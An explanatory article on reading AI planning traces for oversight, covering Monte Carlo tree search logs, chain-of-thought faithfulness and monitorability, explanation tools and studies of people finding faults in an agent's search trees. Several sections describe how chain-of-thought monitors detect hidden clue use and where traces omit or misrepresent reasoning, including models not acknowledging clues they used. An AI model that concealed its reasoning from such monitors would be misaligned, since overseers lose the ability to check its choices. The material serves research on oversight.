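# Reading an AI System's Planning Traces for Oversight

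## What is a planning trace, and which systems produce one?

Some AI systems choose an action by predicting what the world would look like after each option, working out what could follow from there, and comparing the results. A planning trace is any written record of the options and futures a system considered before acting. Developers read these traces because an action, such as a chess move or a file deletion, doesn't reveal what the system considered before taking it.

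The term "planning trace" covers two things that can look almost alike. A search log records which positions a search program examined, how it scored them, and how often it returned to each. A written search is text in which a language model (a network that generates text piece by piece) sets out options and consequences before it answers. The log records the calculation that picked the action. The written search may also do this, or it may only resemble such a calculation, and readers cannot tell which from its wording.

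### Choosing by search

Take four-in-a-row, a game on a grid of four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns putting a piece on any empty cell, and the first to get four in a line wins. Suppose it is a program's turn, and suppose it looks seriously at only two candidate moves: row 2, column 4, or row 0, column 3. (Programmers count from zero.)

The program needs a transition model, the part of a planner that predicts the next state from a state and an action, to work out what the board would look like after each candidate move. In a board game, a programmer can write the rules into the model, but when nobody knows the rules, the planner has to learn them from experience. The program also needs a value estimate, a number for how good a state or action is likely to be for the planner's objective. In this case, the number is the estimated chance of winning.

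Now some made-up numbers. Right after (2,4) the board looks excellent, at 0.7, and right after (0,3) it looks even, at 0.5. A program that stopped there would play (2,4). One that looks a step further finds two likely replies to (2,4). If the opponent answers at (1,3), the program's chances fall to 0.3; if the opponent answers at (2,2), they stand at 0.6. A competent opponent will answer at (1,3), so (2,4) is really worth 0.3, and the program plays (0,3) instead. (It has not examined the replies to (0,3), and might have had a nasty surprise there too.)

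Programmers say a system "backs up" values when it carries them from later positions back to the present choice. It carries them along a search tree, in which the root is the current state, each branch is an action, and the predicted states are where the branches end. Depth is the number of moves from the root.

The rule in this example is minimax. The program works from the ends of the branches back to the root, taking the highest value among the continuations when it is to move and the lowest when the opponent is. The tree grows very quickly with depth, so real programs rely on pruning, which leaves some branches unexplored.

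For problems with no opponent, such as finding a route across town, the classic method is A* (pronounced "A star"). It keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the smallest total of distance covered plus estimated distance still to go. The estimate can be the straight-line distance on the map. Best-first search, a simpler related method, can use the estimated remaining distance alone, which is quick but can easily lead the search the wrong way. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) ran best-first search on small grids full of obstacles and noted that following the route that looks shortest can easily lead to a dead end.

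Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree by repeated sampling. The best-known program that uses it is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, and *AlphaViT* (2024) describes AlphaZero's procedure. Each round starts at the root and follows branches down to a position that the search has not yet expanded. A network evaluates that position. The program uses this value to update the average value of every move along the path, and adds one to each move's visit count. After many rounds, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

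During the descent, the program chooses moves using a formula that favours high average values, few visits so far and a large prior. The prior is the probability that a policy network (a network that proposes moves) gives a move before any search. A move with a tiny prior may get no visits at all, which in effect prunes it.

AlphaZero has the rules of its games built in. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which learns its own transition model. MuZero plans with latent states rather than predicted boards. A latent state is a vector of numbers that a learned planner uses in place of a readable description of the world. MuZero computes the first one from the real position, and each later one from a latent state and a candidate move. It is trained only to make these vectors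 support good predictions of moves, values and rewards, so they need not correspond to a board that a person could draw.

### How a tree becomes a line of text

A tree branches, and a text file does not. Serialization is the conversion of one into the other, and nested brackets are a common way to do it. The little tree from the example comes out as

[[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2)]], [(0,3)]]

In words, the list means "Consider row 2, column 4; the opponent might answer at row 1, column 3, or at row 2, column 2. Or consider row 0, column 3, and look no further." Each inner pair of brackets holds a move and everything that might follow it. The list comes from *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses this notation for trees extracted from language models' prose about four-in-a-row.

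This line no longer shows the values or the choice. A reader who had only the brackets could not tell that the reply at (1,3) ruled out the first move. A good search log keeps more. For example, AlphaZero stores a visit count, a total value, an average value and a prior for every branch.

Language models' own traces also often omit where a new branch starts. A model writes that it will try another approach, and the reader has to guess which earlier position it has gone back to. Kang and colleagues trained models on two versions of the same searches. One listed only each action and its result, while the other added a pointer to the state each step started from. With the pointers, the models solved more problems and needed fewer steps, so the ambiguity hinders the model's own search as well as making the trace harder for a person to follow.

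### Four kinds of system

In a search program such as AlphaZero, the mechanism that chooses the move also produces the trace. The program plays the most-visited move and logs the visit counts, so anyone with the log can check whether the move played had the highest count. MuZero draws its move at random in proportion to the visit counts, so its log gives the probability of each move but doesn't determine which one is played.

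When a language model writes out a search, the same network generates the branches, the verdicts on them and the final answer, with no separate program choosing between branches. Its chain of thought, the text it generates before the answer or action, can still be a necessary part of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the structure of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. Information in a Transformer passes upwards through a fixed number of layers, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text already written. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the chain of thought at some point.

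That is a good argument that the model relies on some of the text to solve hard tasks, but it does not show that any particular branch mattered. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasoning an overseer most wants to see may not be in the text. Finding out whether a written search produced the choice or only accompanied it requires an experiment, such as deleting a branch and running the model again.

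A planning trace's format doesn't show what kind of system produced it. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained on minimax trees serialized into text, with position values from game engines. Given a chess position, the model writes out its own tree, including position values, and ends with a move. This tree could pass for the log of a minimax program, but no program compared the values and took the highest or lowest. The network predicted every item in the tree, including the results of comparisons that it may or may not have carried out.

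The same researchers also built the third kind of system, a language model inside an outer search program. In their version, ordinary code runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model for the legal moves, their values and the next board. Other systems of this type, such as Tree of Thoughts and LATS, have a general-purpose language model propose intermediate steps in words. These systems produce both sorts of trace. The search program's log comes from the mechanism that chooses among branches, and it is as exact as AlphaZero's. But when the model writes a sentence at a node explaining why a step looks promising, that sentence may have little to do with the score the step receives.

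The states in such a log can also be wrong. If the model's reply breaks the required format, the outer program in Schultz and colleagues' system rejects it by giving that node a value of minus infinity. But a well-formed reply that describes the wrong board would get through, and the log would then accurately record a search through positions that could never arise.

The last kind of system leaves no planning trace to read. Look-ahead is any computation in which representations of future actions or states influence the present choice, and a network could in principle do this entirely in its internal activity. MuZero provides weak evidence that this happens. It still played Atari video games well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search to a single simulation, so that the policy network alone picked the moves. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during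 training, but it might simply have learned to recognise strong moves. Any explanation that a network generates after planning internally would accompany the choice rather than produce it.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects the computation that produced the choice. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict properties of a system's behaviour, such as misconduct, from its trace. The reader, called the monitor, can be a person or another model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating the two properties as a single virtue called transparency.

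The usual tests of faithfulness and monitorability differ accordingly. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness by giving a predictor a model's answer and chain of thought on one question. The predictor then forecasts the model's answer to a slightly altered question, and the score depends on how much the chain of thought improves the forecast. To test monitorability, the experimenters change the input in a way that shifts the model's answer, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought must detect the change's influence. Even the faithfulness score is a fairly loose proxy for faithfulness as defined above, because it rests on behaviour; nobody can observe the underlying computation directly.

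A MuZero log is faithful, in that it records the search exactly, but it is nearly impossible to monitor because every predicted state is a vector of numbers. Researchers can translate some of these vectors. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded the latent states of a search in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, and found both valid positions and blurred, invalid ones. Size is an obstacle even when the states are ordinary chess boards. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searches 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, searches 70 million, so a log of one minute of Stockfish's search would have about four billion entries. Someone would have to shorten that log before anyone could read it, and Weld and Bansal (2018) argue in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*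 that any simplification of a system this complex loses some faithfulness.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, presents the opposite case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave language models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. When the clues were easy, the models often didn't acknowledge using them in their chains of thought, which makes those traces unfaithful. A second model, which saw the problem, the chain of thought and the answer but not the clue, still detected 99.3% of the cases of clue use and correctly cleared 96.2% of the cases in which a model had solved the problem honestly. Detection stayed at about 99% for clues so simple that the models didn't need to reason about them in writing. METR had prompted the models to use the clues reliably, which may have left more signs in the text than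 ordinary use would.

Monitorability also depends on who is reading the trace. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models grade another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. For the main model under test, the jury's grades exactly matched the human grades 42% of the time. Giving every analysis the top grade would have matched 53% of the time. Two people working from the same material agreed moderately well. The traces held enough for a human expert to work with, but this jury could not use it, though a stronger one might.

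### Who can see the traces

All of this requires access to the model's chain of thought. The company that runs a language model normally has the complete text, while outsiders often get a summary or nothing. Chen and colleagues ran their four-in-a-row tournament with 27 models but could analyse the reasoning of only 14, because the proprietary models returned summaries that left out intermediate steps.

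A summary can drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor would look for and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues raise this risk but don't measure it. However, Korbak and colleagues recommend neither for nor against publishing full chains of thought, because a company whose users can read all of them has a reason to train the model until its reasoning looks safe.

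## What does a logged search tree say about why an action was chosen?

A developer with a search program's complete log can recompute every step that led to its action. Monte Carlo tree search is a good example because one short formula guides the whole search.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a program of AlphaZero's type must choose between moves A, B and C, and has time for 100 simulations. Values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In each simulation, the program follows the highest-scoring branches down to an unexpanded position (selection), adds it to the tree with a prior for every legal move (expansion), estimates its value (evaluation), and updates the average values and visit counts along the path (backup). Programs without a network often estimate the value by playing a quick, mostly random game from that position to the end. In a two-player game, the value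 flips at each level during backup, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

The score in the selection step is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average value over the simulations that have gone through it, P is its prior, and n is its visit count. N is the number of simulations that have gone through the current position, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which shrinks with each visit to the action. The search therefore tries an action with a large prior early, but keeps favoring it only if its simulations return good values.

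With c = 1.5, the root looks like this after the 100th simulation:

| Action | Prior (P) | Visits (n) | Average value (Q) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 68 | 0.55 | 0.130 | 0.680 |
| B | 0.39 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.177 | 0.677 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

A's bonus, for instance, is 1.5 × 0.60 × 10 / 69. The program gives unvisited moves a value of 0, and C's prior is so small that the program never visited C. A 101st simulation would go to A, but the budget has run out, so the program plays the most-visited move, which is also A. Visit count is a safer criterion than average value, because a move can have a perfect average after only two lucky simulations.

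### How close was the choice?

The scores of 0.680 and 0.677 would be close even if A were a much better move than B. Each simulation goes to the move with the highest score, and the visit lowers that move's bonus, so the moves that the program keeps returning to have similar scores for most of the search. The visit counts and average values are more informative. A's average is 0.05 higher than B's, and 19 of A's visits would have had to go to B instead for B to win.

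The log also shows how much the prior contributed to the choice of A. If A and B had equal priors and kept their averages of 0.55 and 0.50, the formula would split the visits about 59 to 41, and A would still win. If they kept their original priors but B's average rose to 0.60, A would win by about 52 visits to 48, even though the search had found B to be the better move. These figures are approximate because the averages in a real search would shift along with the visits. With only 100 simulations, the policy network's prior can outweigh what the search finds, and anyone who has the priors, averages and counts can see when this has happened.

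A reader can find the expected line of play by following the most-visited branch from A, then the most-visited reply to that, and so on. Later moves in the line are less trustworthy because A's 68 visits are split among all the replies and the moves that follow them.

Real logs can be far more lopsided than this one. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes a board-game agent that prints an explanation of each move from its search statistics. In one example from the game Breakthrough, the chosen move received 5,146 of 7,351 simulations, while the next-best move received 197. Their averages corresponded to win probabilities of 87% and 74%, respectively.

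In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the agent played a move with an estimated 54.04% chance of winning, although another move's estimate was 0.02 percentage points higher. It chose the move that the search had visited more often. It would be natural but false to say that the agent picked the move with the highest estimated chance of winning.

### Rerunning the search

A log like this supports only the claim that this procedure plays A given these priors, values and transition model. It doesn't establish that A is a good move or that 0.55 is a sensible value for it.

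But the claim is causal, and a developer can test it by changing one leaf value (the network's estimate for a position at the end of a branch) and rerunning the search. Suppose one of the 32 simulations through B ended in a position that the network valued at 0.1 but a strong player values at 0.9. Changing the value to 0.9 raises B's average from 0.50 to 0.525.

If the program reached that position in its tenth simulation, the developer has to restart the search from there with the higher value. Correcting the average in the finished tree isn't enough, because the higher value could have sent the eleventh simulation somewhere else and led the search to positions it never examined in the original run. If B gets the most visits in the new run, the choice of A depended on that one estimate.

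Even if the program still chooses A, the estimate may have mattered. B might have two separate refutations, either of which is enough to make the program reject it. Changing only one would then have no effect, and the developer would have to change both to find out.

Editing the search tree tests what caused the move, because nothing else in the program can pick the move. A developer can also edit a language model's written search, but the model's answer may never have depended on the edited line.

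A rerun needs quite a lot of stored information besides the tree:

- The starting position and the transition model. A learned transition model can change with every round of training, so the log must identify the exact version.
- The version of the network. An edited search can reach positions that the original never evaluated, and no stored value exists for those.
- The settings, including c, the number of simulations and the rule for the final choice. A program that searches for a fixed time will complete fewer simulations on a busy machine, so a time limit alone is not enough.
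- The priors and leaf values, in the order in which they arrived. The network could in principle produce them again, but calculations on different hardware can differ in the last decimal places. When two scores are nearly equal, as they usually are, a tiny difference can send a simulation down another branch.
- The random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. MuZero draws its final move at random, and planners for uncertain environments also draw the outcomes of their actions.

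The developer should first rerun the search unchanged. If this doesn't reproduce the original tree, something is missing from the log, and an edited run would prove very little. Even with the same seed, an edited search may use its random numbers in a different order, so the developer should run both versions with many seeds and compare how often each action is chosen.

### What agent-tracing tools record instead

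Developers of language-model agents usually work from a different kind of record. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for a dashboard that displays agents' activity, describes a record of model responses, tool calls and handoffs between agents, with the inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step. In the sample session, a main agent and two helpers produced 11 groups of model responses and 10 tool calls in 97 seconds.

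A developer can use this to see which command an agent ran and what it returned. The documentation lists no field for actions the agent considered and rejected, or for how close they came to being chosen. Rejected actions appear only if the model wrote about them. I don't think better software alone would fix this, because a language-model agent without an outer search program has no scored list of actions to save.

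*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents keep a fuller record, called a "Minimal Explanation Packet." It includes a plan summary with rejected alternatives, the inputs and outputs of each tool, digital signatures, and hashes, which are short codes computed from the data to reveal later changes. An automatic check would hold back a decision if the packet lacked a signature, the hashes didn't match, or the executed steps differed too much from the plan. The paper is a survey and leaves tests with deployed systems and users to future work.

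The sample packet lists one rejected option, a web-search tool, and gives no score or reason for the rejection. A hash can show that nobody altered this entry afterwards, but not that the agent ever compared the web search with the tool it used. Only an entry written by the code that made the selection could show that.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to record events automatically from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their category. But *Record keeping*, a guide to this duty, points out that the AI Act doesn't specify which data to log.

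### Answering "why not B?" by planning again

Few people will read 100 simulations, and someone who questions a decision usually has a particular alternative in mind. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) describes a way to answer "why A rather than B?" The user selects an action in a finished plan and replaces it with another that was possible at that point. The planner then builds a new plan around the replacement, and the user compares the two plans.

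One way to explain why a planner chose action A over a user's suggestion, B, is to make a plan with B and compare the two plans. This approach is based on doubt that users get much from a planner's internal scores, so the explanation doesn't come from the original search. If the plan with B is worse, the user has a good reason to accept A, but it may not be the reason the planner chose A. The plan with B may also be better, because planners for problems with timing and continuous quantities often miss the best plan.

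The result depends on how the software forces B into the plan, as Borgo and colleagues show with a delivery problem. Two packages must go to two places, and the planner uses two trucks, finishing after 62 units of time. The user would like to keep one truck in reserve, so they ask why the first package doesn't go into the same truck as the second. When the planner replans from scratch, with an instruction to load the first package into that truck at some point, it swaps the packages between the trucks. Both trucks still go out, so the user's question remains unanswered.

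When the planner instead keeps everything up to the user's change and replans from there, it delivers both packages with one truck in 104 time units. But this second method fails on a variant in which one driver starts far away. The driver still makes the long walk because it was in the original plan, even though a second driver is no longer needed, and the one-truck plan takes 186 units. A user would therefore conclude that the one-truck option is far slower than it is. Planning the parts before and after the change separately removes the walk and brings the time back to 104 units.

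The tool in Eifler and Hoffmann's *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) looks for sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although any smaller selection from the set can be achieved. In one example, the user asks why a truck doesn't avoid a certain road, and the answer is that avoiding it would make it impossible to carry two particular packages in the same truck. This holds for every possible plan within the fuel limit, rather than just for a single comparison plan, provided that the model of the problem is right.

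Eifler and Hoffmann tested the tool on six planning researchers from their own group, who tried to find a plan worth as many points as possible in at most ten rounds. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 of a possible 14 points, in an average of 6.3 rounds. Of the three who could not, one gave up after five rounds, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points. Eifler and Hoffmann call the study preliminary, since each group had only three people. The study measured whether the answers helped people find better plans, not whether they helped people understand how the planner chose.

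If B was impossible rather than just worse, an explanation can meet a strict standard. *Why Not?* (2026), a paper on mission planning, requires that every constraint in the explanation is part of the model, that the constraints together rule out B, and that removing any one of them makes B possible. A program can check all three conditions. If B was possible but scored lower, the explanation is harder to reduce to a short list of reasons, because a score in a search tree averages many simulations and no single one may be decisive.

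### Checking the tree with temporal logic

Other tools do read the original tree. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) presents one for a transport service that uses Monte Carlo tree search to assign passengers to vehicles. Its intended users are dispatchers, most of whom know nothing about tree search.

Computation tree logic is a formal language for statements about branching futures. It can express that a condition holds at every point on every branch, or that it holds somewhere on at least one branch. To ask whether a passenger will arrive late, a dispatcher fills in a question template. The software translates the question into a formula stating that the estimated arrival is within the allowed time in all futures, checks the formula at each position in the tree, and records every violation. A second template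 turns the results into sentences. One sample answer gives about 150 simulated futures, an average delay of 23 minutes with a range of 19 to 27, and a late arrival in about 10% of cases.

When a dispatcher asks "why not this other vehicle?", the software first checks whether using it would have broken a constraint, such as the passenger limit, and then whether it would have made pickup or drop-off times worse. The search may have barely examined the other vehicle, so the dispatcher can also ask for more detail, which makes the software search further from that branch. The new answer will be better informed, but it will rest on evidence that wasn't available when the software made the assignment. The display should show that evidence separately from the results of the original search.

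The logic describes the search tree exactly, but readers can mistake its output for a description of the world. "All futures" means all the futures that the search simulated. The 10% is a share of the positions in the tree, where good-looking decisions are overrepresented because the search visits them more often, so it isn't the passenger's chance of being late. The templates can also mislead readers. The sample answer gives the vehicle's four other stops as the primary reason for the delay, but only the number of stops comes from the tree. The template supplies the words "primary reason", and the software didn't rerun the search without the stops to see whether the delay went away.

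An and colleagues asked 82 people to compare these explanations with a map and with a picture of the search tree, in five scenarios. Participants rated each from 1 to 5 on how understandable, satisfying and complete it was, and on how much it helped them judge the planner's reliability. The written explanations scored highest on all four questions in every scenario. People found the tree picture less understandable than the map, and they didn't get noticeably better at reading it with practice. These ratings measure how people felt about the explanations, and a fluent explanation of a bad decision might well have scored just as highly. Testing whether people can find a planner's mistakes would need a different kind of study.

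Templates also cause problems in Kowalski and colleagues' proof-of-concept game-playing agent. In a game of Gomoku, the agent reported that 95 moves had a higher win probability than the one it played, and that the best of them was better by 45.09 percentage points. Since the move it played had a win probability of 54.91%, the best move's must have been exactly 100%. The program had probably tried that move only a few times and won each time. The template uses the phrase "win probability" regardless of how many simulations the number is based on, even though the agent's log shows 1,111 visits for the chosen move and only 5 for one of the others.

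### Letting a language model answer

Templates restrict what people can ask, and a language model can remove that restriction. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to sort a freely worded question about a decision into one of 26 types and translate it into logic. Ordinary code then gets the evidence from the tree, and the model writes the answer.

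They tested the system on 620 questions and used an automatic measure to check whether the answers were factually consistent. With Llama 3.1 as the language model, 68% of first answers passed, compared with 26% when Llama answered without the framework. With a GPT model, the figures were 72% and 42%. Roughly three answers in ten still failed with the framework, even though code had extracted the evidence. The model can misread the question, write the wrong formula or misreport a correct result, and the automatic measure presumably makes some mistakes too.

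Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, drop the logic because experts have to rewrite it for each new problem. They save the tree with each position's visit count, estimated value, available actions, links to other positions and possible outcomes. A language model finds the part of the tree the question is about and answers from the statistics there. If that part has too little data, the program searches further before the model answers.

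Lu and colleagues tested the system on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The model identified the right position in 20 cases but the right action in only 15. Answering about the wrong action is a particularly awkward error because every number in the answer may be correct. They also checked whether the answers mentioned the agent's action, the action in the question and the relevant risks. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed all the checks that applied to them. The researchers did not test the system with users, and they describe the results as preliminary.

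One of their sample answers shows how much a check for mentions can miss. When asked why the agent went left, the model answered that Left had the highest average value, −0.733, and gave the total value and the 363 visits needed to confirm that average. But it put the risk of going down at 34.1% and, a few lines later, at 78.4%, and it didn't mention going up.

The answer also gave high risk as the agent's reason for rejecting the other moves and described Left as relatively safe. It listed Left's risk as 58.4%, which is lower than Down's only if the second figure for Down is correct. The standard selection formula has no separate term for risk. Falling into a hole affects the choice by lowering a move's average value, so the program never compared the risk percentages given as reasons in the model's answer.

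## Can people find an agent's faults by reading its search tree?

An exact search log can still contain many mistakes, such as predicted positions that the rules forbid or high values for lost positions. Between 2020 and 2022, a group at Oregon State University studied whether people can spot such errors. It designed a game, trained an agent to play it by tree search, and showed the agent's trees to the agent's own developers and to game players with no training in AI.

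### The Tug of War agent

The game, Tug of War, runs on the engine of the strategy game StarCraft II. Each player has one base in a top lane and one in a bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, each player picks a lane and buys buildings there, and every building produces one unit per round. The three types of unit (marines, banelings and immortals) beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Units march and fight without further orders. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

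Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe the agent, which has three learned parts. An action ranker scores the possible purchases, a transition model predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, and a value function estimates the chance of winning from there. (The ranker and the value function are one network used in two ways.)

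At each decision, the agent keeps the 20 best-ranked purchases for itself and the 10 best-ranked for the enemy, and predicts the next state for all 200 pairs. From each of those states it looks one round further, with 5 purchases of its own and 3 of the enemy's. That makes 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 end positions per decision, each one minute ahead. The value function scores them, and minimax passes the scores back to the root.

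A reader may be able to find an agent's faults without reading all 3,000 futures in its search tree. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) compares the scores at the ends of the branches to axioms and the minimax result to a theorem. Ordinary code derives the result from the scores, so a reader who trusts that code can look for a wrong score or a bad prediction without following the whole derivation. The readable states help, since they list the health of each base, the buildings, the money, and how many units of each kind stand in each quarter of a lane.

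### Five developers and 13 lost games

The first readers were three of the agent's software developers and two of its designers, the people who knew it best. They spent about four hours, over several sessions, trying to find as many faults as they could.

They started with 13 games that the agent had lost, since mistakes had probably contributed to the losses. Examining early decisions was unproductive because the agent gave nearly every option the same chance of winning. A strong player can recover from almost anything at that stage. They then examined decisions just before the agent's estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, and decisions where the estimates varied sharply across the 20 options.

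These places revealed several kinds of fault. In one tree, the agent expected a badly damaged base to have more health a round later, which the game doesn't allow. In another, it expected the enemy to field two immortals without owning a building that makes them. Two branches with no purchases in the bottom lane led to different numbers of marines there, even though the lanes are independent. The value function was also inconsistent. For two nearly identical lines of play that ended in nearly identical positions, it predicted that the agent would win one by destroying the top base and the other by destroying the bottom base.

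In the oddest case, the agent's search tree continued past the end of the game. The agent predicted that one of its bases would have roughly zero health in round 26, which meant it would have lost. It then predicted a round 27, gave itself some chance of winning from there, and passed that chance back up the tree. Lam and colleagues point out that this might be a fault in the code that builds the tree, which should have stopped at round 26. Reviewers should therefore check that code as well as the agent's predictions.

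These errors did not necessarily show in the purchase the agent chose, so someone who watched only its play could have missed them all.

The group also noticed that most of the faults were easy to state in general terms. They wrote a script to look for rising base health in every tree from six lost games. In four of those games, the agent had predicted shortly before it lost that base health would rise, sometimes by more than 10%.

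The evidence doesn't establish that this fault made the agent lose those games. The agent usually won in training, so it had seen few badly damaged bases, and its predictions may be least accurate in games that it is already losing. Correcting the predicted health and rerunning the search would show whether the fault caused the losses, but the case study reports no such test. It also doesn't count the faults that the developers overlooked, so it shows that experts can find faults in a tree but not what share of them they find.

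### After-action review

Lam and colleagues suspected that reading without a procedure would often fail, and their colleagues had already been working on a procedure for this. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) adapted the after-action review for people who have to judge an AI agent. The U.S. Army devised the review in the 1970s to debrief soldiers after training.

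A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's goal. Then, for each decision under review, the reader says what should happen next, watches what happens, and uses the search tree to explain why. The reader also says what they would change and whether they would let the agent make decisions like this on their behalf. The review ends with general lessons about the agent.

Eleven students who knew strategy games but had taken no AI classes tried the method on printed trees. Only one said it didn't help, and that student didn't feel a need for help. But several drew conclusions that the trees didn't support. One was certain that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base as part of a long-term plan. The agent may have had no such plan, and the tree could not have shown one because the search only went two rounds deep.

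Dodge and colleagues followed this with a study of 22 more students, using an interactive display. Some students saw the tree, while the others saw only its first row, which contained the agent's possible purchases and their estimated values. That row is about all that could be shown for an agent without a transition model. Both groups saw the same agent make the same choices.

The students with the tree made 9 bug reports and 48 statements that drew on the explanation, while the students without it made 4 and 20. All four bug reports from students without the tree were complaints about strategy, such as why the agent hadn't spent its remaining money. Students with the tree made similar complaints, but they could also check a prediction against what happened next and find it wrong. These are small numbers from a qualitative study, but the difference in the kinds of reports makes sense because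 students without the tree couldn't see the predictions.

Of the 21 students whose screen recordings survived, 10 only panned and zoomed the display, so they saw only the part of the search that the designers had chosen to show first.

### Ten known faults, 65 readers

An experimenter has to know which faults are there to measure how many people miss. The experiment in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) used ten known faults in the search trees for two decisions. Five were bad predictions of the next state and five were bad estimates of the outcome.

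Sixty-five people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had taken no AI courses were each assigned by coin flip to one of two groups. Everyone had a tutorial, watched a replay of a game that the agent lost, predicted the agent's next purchase, and described what the agent did. They then had between 10 and 40 minutes to study the same search tree for that decision and to mark and describe anything that looked like a problem.

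The 33 people in the guided group followed an after-action review. They also had to say why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, for the decision and for every problem they reported. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and they could label each problem. The 32 unguided readers moved around the tree as they liked.

Readers could earn two points for each fault, one for marking the right place and one for describing what was wrong. A partial description earned half a point. Recall is the share of the 20 available points that a reader earned. Precision is the reader's points divided by twice the number of reports they submitted, because each fault was worth two points.

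| Average per reader | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten faults | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Recall, bad predictions | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall, bad estimates | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

Readers guided by the review earned nearly three times as much credit as unguided readers, and more of them found every fault. Khanna and colleagues describe guided readers as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that number is an odds ratio, which comes out higher than a ratio of probabilities. The gain in precision is less secure than the gain in recall. It only just reached statistical significance, and it was not significant when the researchers looked at the two kinds of fault separately.

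It is hard to say which part of the procedure produced the effect. Guided readers answered more questions, covered the tree more systematically, used labels and spent significantly more time on the task. Any of these could account for much of the effect. Readers whose labels named a concept from AI, a counting error or a concept from the game tended to score higher, but people who understand a fault well are also better able to label it.

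The recall of 0.233 matters as much as the improvement for anyone hoping to rely on human readers. Even with the review, people missed about three quarters of the faults, and the experiment had made the search easier for them in several ways. The faults all arose naturally, but people in pilot sessions rarely noticed them, so the experimenters exaggerated nine of the ten. In one, the tree showed 21 marines in a lane where the agent's buildings could have produced at most four. The experimenters also picked the two decisions, and they displayed only 5 of the 20 purchases the agent had searched: the top two, the bottom two and one from the middle. They chose the displayed part to include the evidence for every fault.

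The only fault the researchers left at its original size was a missing marine. Three branches had the same purchases in the top lane, so they should have led to the same units there, but one branch had one marine fewer, and no unguided reader found the error.

The readers also had no background in AI and only two hours for the whole session, and nobody told them what would count as a fault. An engineer with a week would presumably do better, so 0.233 isn't a general rate for human readers.

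The low precision would also matter in practice, because a developer who followed up every report from the guided group would spend most of their time on repeats or on claims that weren't among the ten faults. Some of those claims may have been fair criticism of the agent's strategy. All ten listed faults contradicted the game's rules or another part of the tree, so a careful outsider can prove they are errors. A plausible but wrong estimate would be much harder to catch, and a good purchase that the ranker discarded before the search began would not appear in the tree.

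### From reading to testing

Khanna and colleagues found their ten faults with scripts rather than by reading. The scripts looked for violations of the game's rules, and the researchers checked the results by hand. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) turned this practice into a method they call CheckList for reinforcement learning, which they borrowed from software for testing language systems. A person writes a rule that the agent's predictions should never or very rarely break, and a database query looks for violations in every tree from a game.

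The rules come in three classes:

- A static rule concerns a single state. If there are immortals on the field, for example, their owner must have a building that makes them.
- A transition rule compares a state with the one predicted to follow it. The health of a base in the second state must not exceed its health in the first.
- A symmetry rule compares a state with an altered copy. The software swaps the top and bottom lanes, runs the agent's networks on the result, and checks that the predictions have swapped too. The original log isn't enough for this, because the networks never saw the altered state during the game.

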